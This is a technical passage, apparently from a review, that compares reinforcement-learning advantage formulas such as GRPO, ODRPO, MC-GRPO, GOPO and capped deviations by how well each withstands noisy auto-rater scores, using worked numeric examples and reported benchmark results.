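A response that scored 8 passes all three thresholds and gets 0.58 + 1.00 + 1.73 = +3.31. A 7 gets +1.00, a 6 gets −1.00 and a 5 gets −3.31. Dividing these totals by their standard deviation gives ±1.35 and ±0.41, almost the same as GRPO's ±1.34 and ±0.45. The thresholds therefore barely change the advantages in this group when the scores are correct.

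Patel and colleagues also multiply each threshold's results by a weight before adding them up. The Gini weight is

√k × (0.1 + 4μₖ(1 − μₖ))

The term 4μₖ(1 − μₖ) equals 1 when half the group passes threshold k and shrinks as the verdicts become more one-sided. The factor √k gives higher thresholds more weight, to keep pushing the policy towards better answers. The Gini-Median weight also multiplies 4μₖ(1 − μₖ) by exp(−(M − k)/2) for every threshold k below the group's median score M. This reduces the influence of thresholds that most of the group already passes.

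ODRPO can use MaxRL's divisor instead, dividing each threshold's results by μₖ. Unlike the mean of graded scores, μₖ is a probability, as MaxRL requires.

### One false score under ODRPO

Patel and colleagues expect the thresholds to confine an error to a narrow part of the scale. This works for small errors. If the auto-rater scores a response 7 when it should be a 6, only the verdict at threshold 7 changes, and the statistics for the other nine thresholds stay correct.

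An 8 scored as 1, however, wrongly fails seven thresholds. At thresholds 2 to 5 it is the only failure, so it gets −2.65 at each, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. The next table shows the results for the whole group, with each group's ODRPO totals divided by their standard deviation for comparison with GRPO.

| True score | Score given | GRPO | ODRPO, equal weights | ODRPO, Gini | ODRPO, Gini-Median |
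|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.19 | +0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 7 | +0.69 | +0.59 | +0.80 | +0.86 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.19 | +1.15 | +1.37 | +1.56 |
| 8 | 1 | −2.32 | −2.41 | −2.05 | −1.68 |

With equal weights, ODRPO is slightly more sensitive to the error than GRPO. It keeps 49% of the contrast between the 5s and the correctly scored 8, while GRPO keeps 56%. Gini weights keep 73%, and Gini-Median weights about 90%. The advantages of the 6s still change sign with equal or Gini weights, but are almost exactly zero with Gini-Median weights. ODRPO's protection therefore comes from the Gini and Gini-Median weights, which discount thresholds that nearly every response passes.

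ODRPO's protection also works mainly against false low scores. If the auto-rater scores one of the 5s as a 10, the error affects thresholds above the median, which the Gini-Median weight does not reduce and √k weights more heavily. Contrast falls to 72% with Gini-Median weights, 76% with Gini weights and 77% with GRPO. The poor response gets an advantage of about +2 under all three. False high scores are probably more dangerous than false low ones when they recur, and ODRPO offers no extra protection against them in this example.

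In their experiments, Patel and colleagues rescaled the totals over the whole batch instead of within each group. One false score then barely changes the gap in advantage between a 5 and an 8, but the group containing it gains influence over the policy, as it does under Dr. GRPO. Before rescaling, the false 1 raises the group's total squared advantage from 48 to 233 with equal weights, from 296 to 518 with Gini weights, and from 268 to 346 with Gini-Median weights.

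Batch scaling helps with groups of equally good responses. When seven responses score 7 and one happens to score 8, GRPO reinforces the lucky response twice as strongly as a true 8 in the example group, while ODRPO with Gini weights and batch scaling reinforces it about half as strongly.

### Results with one score per response

Patel and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO, MaxRL and the ODRPO version of each. Besides AlpacaEval, they tested the policies on FACTS-grounding-v2, which measures whether answers stick to a supplied document, and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions such as length limits. The table compares each standard formula with its Gini-Median version.

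| Policy and formula | FACTS-grounding | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.190 → 0.200 | 0.569 → 0.581 | 0.648 → 0.661 | +2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 0.142 → 0.163 | 0.532 → 0.572 | 0.661 → 0.644 | +3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.122 → 0.130 | 0.553 → 0.564 | 0.652 → 0.652 | +1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 0.117 → 0.133 | 0.553 → 0.560 | 0.643 → 0.664 | +3.3% |

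With Gini weights, the averages rose by 1.2% to 2.9%. The largest relative gain on any benchmark was 14.8%, on FACTS-grounding, but this was only 2.1 percentage points from a low base. Across both weightings, ODRPO did better in all eight comparisons on FACTS-grounding and all eight on AlpacaEval. On IFEval it did better in four, worse in three and the same in one.

ODRPO adds almost no time to training. On the larger policy, a step took about 31.1 seconds with GRPO and 30.4 with the Gini-Median version of ODRPO, a difference within the normal variation between steps.

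ODRPO may also make training more stable. The GRPO run's average reward crashed about 60% of the way through the dataset, while the ODRPO runs kept improving. Patel and colleagues suspect that the GRPO policy collapsed. They report no repeated runs, so the crash could be a regular weakness of GRPO in this setting or just chance.

With one score per response, ODRPO built on MaxRL reached 0.569 on AlpacaEval with Gini weights and 0.572 with Gini-Median weights. Ordinary MaxRL's best result with majority voting was 0.546. But ordinary GRPO did about as well with a single score, so MaxRL's poor fit with graded scores may explain much of this gap.

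### Whether noise explains the gains

ODRPO modestly improved most results in these experiments. The experiments do not show that it did so by withstanding noise, because Patel and colleagues did not add noise to the scores or compare the formulas on scores known to be accurate.

Their voting experiment comes closest to such a test. If ODRPO helps because it copes with sampling noise, its lead should shrink when voting removes some of that noise. With one score per response, the Gini-Median version led MaxRL by 4.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval. With 32 votes, it reached 0.598 and led by more than 5 points. The lead did not shrink, which suggests that something other than sampling noise accounts for much of it. Voting does not remove fixed errors, so ODRPO might be helping with those.

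The comparison of weights also suggests that resistance to outliers did not produce the gains. If it had, Gini weights should have done better than equal weights, which protect the correctly scored responses worst in the example group. But for the larger policy with GRPO's divisor, equal weights gave the best AlpacaEval result of the three versions (0.593) and a higher overall average than Gini weights. The differences are small enough that chance could have changed the order.

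Batch scaling is another possible explanation. Patel and colleagues describe applying it after adding up the thresholds, a step that only ODRPO has. This matters most for MaxRL, whose advantages in the example group have a standard deviation of 0.17. Scaling that standard deviation to about 1 makes the advantages nearly six times as large and correspondingly weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run with ordinary MaxRL or Dr. GRPO advantages and the same batch scaling would separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the scaling.

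### A single objective

Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using thresholds. They show that GRPO and MaxRL do not steadily increase any single quantity when applied to graded scores.

To see why, suppose each group has two responses and the only possible scores are 1, 2 and 3. GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one −1, however far apart their scores are. If GRPO were increasing some quantity J, moving a little probability from one score to another would raise J by that probability times the difference between the two scores' average advantages.

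If a policy that always scores 1 gradually changes into one that always scores 2, the difference in average advantage is 1 throughout, so J rises by 1. Changing that policy into one that always scores 3 raises J by another 1, for a total of 2. If the policy instead changes gradually from always scoring 1 to always scoring 3 without ever scoring 2, the difference is again 1 throughout, so J rises by only 1. The two routes have the same start and end but different totals, so no such J exists.

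ODRPO avoids this problem because a score of 3 beats a score of 1 at two thresholds but beats a score of 2 at only one. With GRPO's divisor, equal weights and large groups, it maximises a quantity proportional to the sum of arcsin(√Pₖ) over the thresholds, where Pₖ is the probability that a response scores at least k. Since arcsin(√Pₖ) is steepest when Pₖ is near 0 or 1, a small increase in Pₖ raises the objective more at thresholds that the policy almost never or almost always passes.

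The guarantee doesn't cover the method as Patel and colleagues trained it. They acknowledge that batch scaling breaks the guarantee, and that the Gini-Median weights also break it because the median links the thresholds to one another. They suggest dropping batch scaling and replacing the group's median with a running median.

Dr. GRPO already has a single objective, the average score, and needs no thresholds. Having a single objective also does not show that a formula can withstand noise, because Pₖ is the probability of the score the auto-rater gives, including its errors.

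### Centring on the median

MC-GRPO, which Kim proposed after finding that wrong signs are common in small groups, uses the median in place of the mean:

A = (r − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their median. One extreme score can change a mean a lot but usually changes a median very little.

Kim samples one more response than the planned group size. This makes the number of responses odd, so one response lies exactly at the median. That response has an advantage of zero, and the algorithm leaves it out of the update, so the policy trains on the planned number of responses.

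This example keeps eight responses, so the median is the midpoint of the two middle scores. With correct scores, the median is 6.5 and the MAD is 1, so the advantages are ±1.5 and ±0.5. If the auto-rater scores one of the 8s as a 1, the median falls to 6 and the MAD stays at 1. The 5s then get −1, the 6s 0, the 7s +1 and the correctly scored 8 gets +2, so the differences in advantage between correctly scored responses don't change.

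The misjudged response, however, gets an advantage of −5, more than twice its penalty under GRPO. This is one side of the trade-off that Li, Tian and colleagues proved for baselines that resist outliers. The advantages also sum to −3 instead of zero, so the update lowers the probability of the group's responses overall.

Ties cause another problem. If seven responses score 7 and one scores 8, the MAD is zero, so the formula divides by a tiny constant that Kim adds to avoid dividing by zero. The lone 8 then gets an enormous advantage unless the software limits it. With pass/fail verdicts and an odd number of responses, more than half the group always shares the median score, so the MAD is always zero. An auto-rater that mostly returns 7s and 8s would often produce a MAD of zero too.

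Kim tested MC-GRPO on mathematics problems that a program graded. The table shows final accuracy for three of the five combinations of policy and dataset.

| Policy and test | Responses trained on per prompt | GRPO | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 2 | 78.9% | 83.5% |
| | 4 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| | 8 | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 2 | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| | 4 | 77.3% | 79.7% |
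| | 8 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 2 | 72.2% | 76.8% |
| | 4 | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| | 8 | 75.8% | 77.0% |

The gains are mostly confined to groups of two and four. The extra response does not explain them, because when Kim sampled one extra response with ordinary GRPO and dropped the one with the smallest advantage, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 79.7% in groups of two and did slightly worse than before in groups of four and eight. This control does not show whether the median or the MAD produced the gains. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 83.5% run sampled three or four responses per prompt.

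The results are weak evidence about auto-raters, because the program's grades were nearly free of error and the noise came from the small group sizes. Kim says it is unclear whether the method would help with noisier rewards. Another test used more finely graded rewards, which are closer to an auto-rater's, but according to the caption, all the reported numbers are placeholders.

### Ranks instead of scores

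Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the scores after using them to put the responses in order. GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) gives the best response an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

A = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

In a group of eight, the advantages for neighbouring ranks are 0.57 apart. The argument for this formula is about learned reward models. Training on pairs of responses teaches a model to order them but does little to make the distances between its scores accurate.

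The order of an auto-rater's scores is also more reliable than their size, but still not very reliable. Across the 16 scoring passes that Patel and colleagues ran, the average correlation between two rankings was only about 0.59 in the median group. Using ranks instead of scores doesn't correct errors that put responses in the wrong order.

Whole-number scores also produce ties, which are rare with reward models. The formula would give one of the two 8s in the example group +2.00 and the other +1.43, with the order depending on how the software breaks the tie. If all eight responses scored 7, arbitrary ranks would give them advantages from −2 to +2 that are pure noise. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks avoids both problems.

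With averaged ranks, the example group's advantages are ±1.71 and ±0.57 when all the scores are correct. If the auto-rater scores one 8 as a 1, the remaining 8 gets +2, the 7s +1.14, the 6s 0, the 5s −1.14 and the misjudged response −2. The gap between the remaining 8 and the 5s is still 92% of its size with correct scores. A false score of 4 would have had the same effect, because only its rank matters.

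Choi and colleagues used GOPO to train three Qwen3 models on summarising, chat and instruction following, with groups of eight responses and rewards from trained reward models. GPT-5 compared the resulting policies with GRPO policies at the same number of training steps. For the largest model, with eight billion parameters, GOPO won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat. On both tasks, it reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

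Part of this speed could come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that GOPO's squared advantages average 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times GRPO's, or 1.71 times for a group of eight. They also find that GOPO policies move away from the starting model faster, so a GOPO policy has changed more than the GRPO policy it is compared with at the same step. Multiplying all of GRPO's advantages by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, would have made the comparison fairer.

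GOPO's experiments, like ODRPO's, did not vary the reward noise. Its gains are consistent with the idea that the order of the scores is more reliable than their size, but do not establish it.

### Capped deviations

Li, Tian and colleagues put a limit on how far any score can count from the centre. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, first finds a centre, θ, that gives outliers less influence than an ordinary mean does. It then passes each score's distance from that centre, u = r − θ, through the function

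χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances stay almost unchanged, while large ones level off at κ. The advantage is χ(u) divided by the square root of the average χ(u)² in the group. Since the divisor also uses the capped values, one outlier can no longer inflate it without limit.

With κ set to 1, distances of 1, 2 and 5 points count as 0.71, 0.89 and 0.98. If the simplest version of the centre is used, the false 1 moves the centre from 6.5 to 5.98. The misjudged response gets an advantage of −1.43, the 5s get −1.02, the 6s +0.04, the 7s +1.04 and the correctly scored 8 gets +1.31. The contrast between the 5s and the 8 remains at 93%.

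Li, Tian and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses, which a reward model had scored. They changed one score in each group by a fixed amount, measured in standard deviations of all the saved scores, and recalculated the advantages without training a policy. The table shows how much of the original contrast between the other 15 responses remained.

| Size of the false change | Ordinary standardising | Robust centre alone | Robust centre and cap |
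|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 14.5% | not reported | 52.9% |
| 16 standard deviations | 3.6% | 3.5% | 52.0% |

All the protection of contrast comes from capping the distances. At 16 standard deviations, replacing the mean with a robust centre but leaving the distances uncapped does no better than ordinary standardising.

These errors are much larger than any that an auto-rater could make in the example group. Most of the variation in the saved scores was between prompts. The typical standard deviation within a group was about a seventh of the overall standard deviation, so a change of 4 overall standard deviations was about 28 times the typical spread within a group. In the example group, scoring an 8 as a 1 is an error of only 6.3 standard deviations.

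The protection also depends heavily on κ. In this test, κ was about six times the typical spread within a group. The equivalent κ in the example group, about 6.8, would keep only 62% of the contrast, little better than GRPO's 56%. A lower κ protects more but also compresses real differences. With κ at 1 and correct scores, an 8 is three times as far from the mean as a 7 but gets less than twice the advantage (1.25 against 0.67).

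Li, Tian and colleagues compared training with RoVR-GSPO to training with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole response can change, rather than the probability of each token. RoVR-GSPO also measures that change differently, so that a few unusual tokens affect it less. The table shows RoVR-GSPO's average gain over GSPO on five mathematics benchmarks, from three runs of each method.

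| Policy | Rewards from an answer checker | Rewards from a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +2.1 points | +4.0 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.3 points | +2.0 points |

The gains were larger with the reward model, whose scores are presumably noisier, as expected of a noise-resistant method. But the new advantage formula accounts for only part of the gains. With Qwen3-4B-Base and the reward model, the formula alone raised the average by 1.0 point, and the change to token handling alone raised it by 2.2.

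Most of the 1.0-point gain came from two of the five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on AIME 2025, a small competition set, and by 2.1 on Gaokao problems. It hardly changed on two others and fell by 0.6 on Minerva-Math.

### Treating near-equal scores as ties

Caps and ranks reduce the influence of large errors. But small score differences between equally good responses can become full-sized advantages, especially under GRPO.

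In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the rewards before the algorithm calculates advantages. They found that popular reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one model scored the men's singles champion at −1.3, a men's doubles champion at −19.3, and a player who had won nothing there that year at −18.8.

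One method estimates a reward model's uncertainty about each response by running the model several times with random parts of the network switched off. It then uses that uncertainty to decide which responses have scores similar enough to cluster together, and gives every response in a cluster the same reward.

This could help with expected scores computed from an auto-rater's token probabilities, because a group of equally good responses would tie again and GRPO would give each of them zero advantage. When an auto-rater returns whole numbers, rounding already produces some of these ties.

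Clustering rewards mainly targets fixed error rather than sampling noise. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that fixed errors do not average out, because a policy can learn which features earn undeserved points. In a simulated task, they mixed a reward for following instructions with a smaller, irrelevant reward for style. A policy trained directly on the mixture learned the style at the expense of the instructions, but one trained on clustered rewards did not. In more realistic training with popular reward models, clustering was never significantly worse than the original rewards on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH, and was often much better.

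How well clustering works depends on where the boundaries fall. In the theoretical model that Viswanathan and colleagues use, a boundary midway between two quality levels separates them perfectly, but one through the middle of a level gives two equally good responses different rewards half the time. The model also assumes that errors are smaller than half the gap between quality levels. An 8 scored as 1 violates this assumption, and no sensible clustering would group it with the other 8.

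### When the low score is correct

The next table applies each formula to two errors in the example group: an 8 scored as a 1 and a 5 scored as a 10. "Share" is the misjudged response's share of the group's total squared advantage, and "contrast" is how much of the difference between the 5s and 8s remains.

| Formula | 8 scored as 1: share | Contrast | 5 scored as 10: share | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
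| GRPO | 67% | 56% | 49% | 77% |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 73% | 49% | 56% | 72% |
| ODRPO, Gini | 52% | 73% | 48% | 76% |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | 35% | 90% | 49% | 72% |
| Median and MAD | 76% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Ranks, ties averaged | 30% | 92% | 30% | 92% |
| Capped deviations, κ = 1 | 26% | 93% | 24% | 94% |

Ranks and caps do best overall because they limit the misjudged response's influence while preserving the contrast between the others. But they limit the influence of every extreme score, including accurate ones. If one response deserves a 10 and the other seven are mediocre, ranking gives it the same +2 it would get for beating them by a single point. A cap reduces its lead similarly.

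When low scores are correct, this could teach the policy to take risks. Suppose answers in a certain style deserve an 8 when their facts are right, but 40% of them invent a fact and deserve a 1. Their average quality is 5.2, well below the 6.3 average of the other seven responses in the example group. Even if the auto-rater scores every answer correctly, some of the formulas encourage this style and others don't.

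| Formula | Advantage when it scores 8 | Advantage when it scores 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +1.50 | −4.63 | −0.95 |
| GRPO | +1.34 | −2.32 | −0.12 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | +1.39 | −1.68 | +0.16 |
| Capped deviations, κ = 1 | +1.25 | −1.43 | +0.18 |
| Ranks, ties averaged | +1.71 | −2.00 | +0.23 |

Dr. GRPO clearly discourages the risky style and GRPO slightly discourages it, while the three most protective formulas reinforce it. Under a rubric with a veto, these formulas protect good answers if most of the auto-rater's 1s are mistakes, because they limit the influence of those scores, but if most of the 1s are correct, they weaken the penalty for the faults the veto was meant to prevent.
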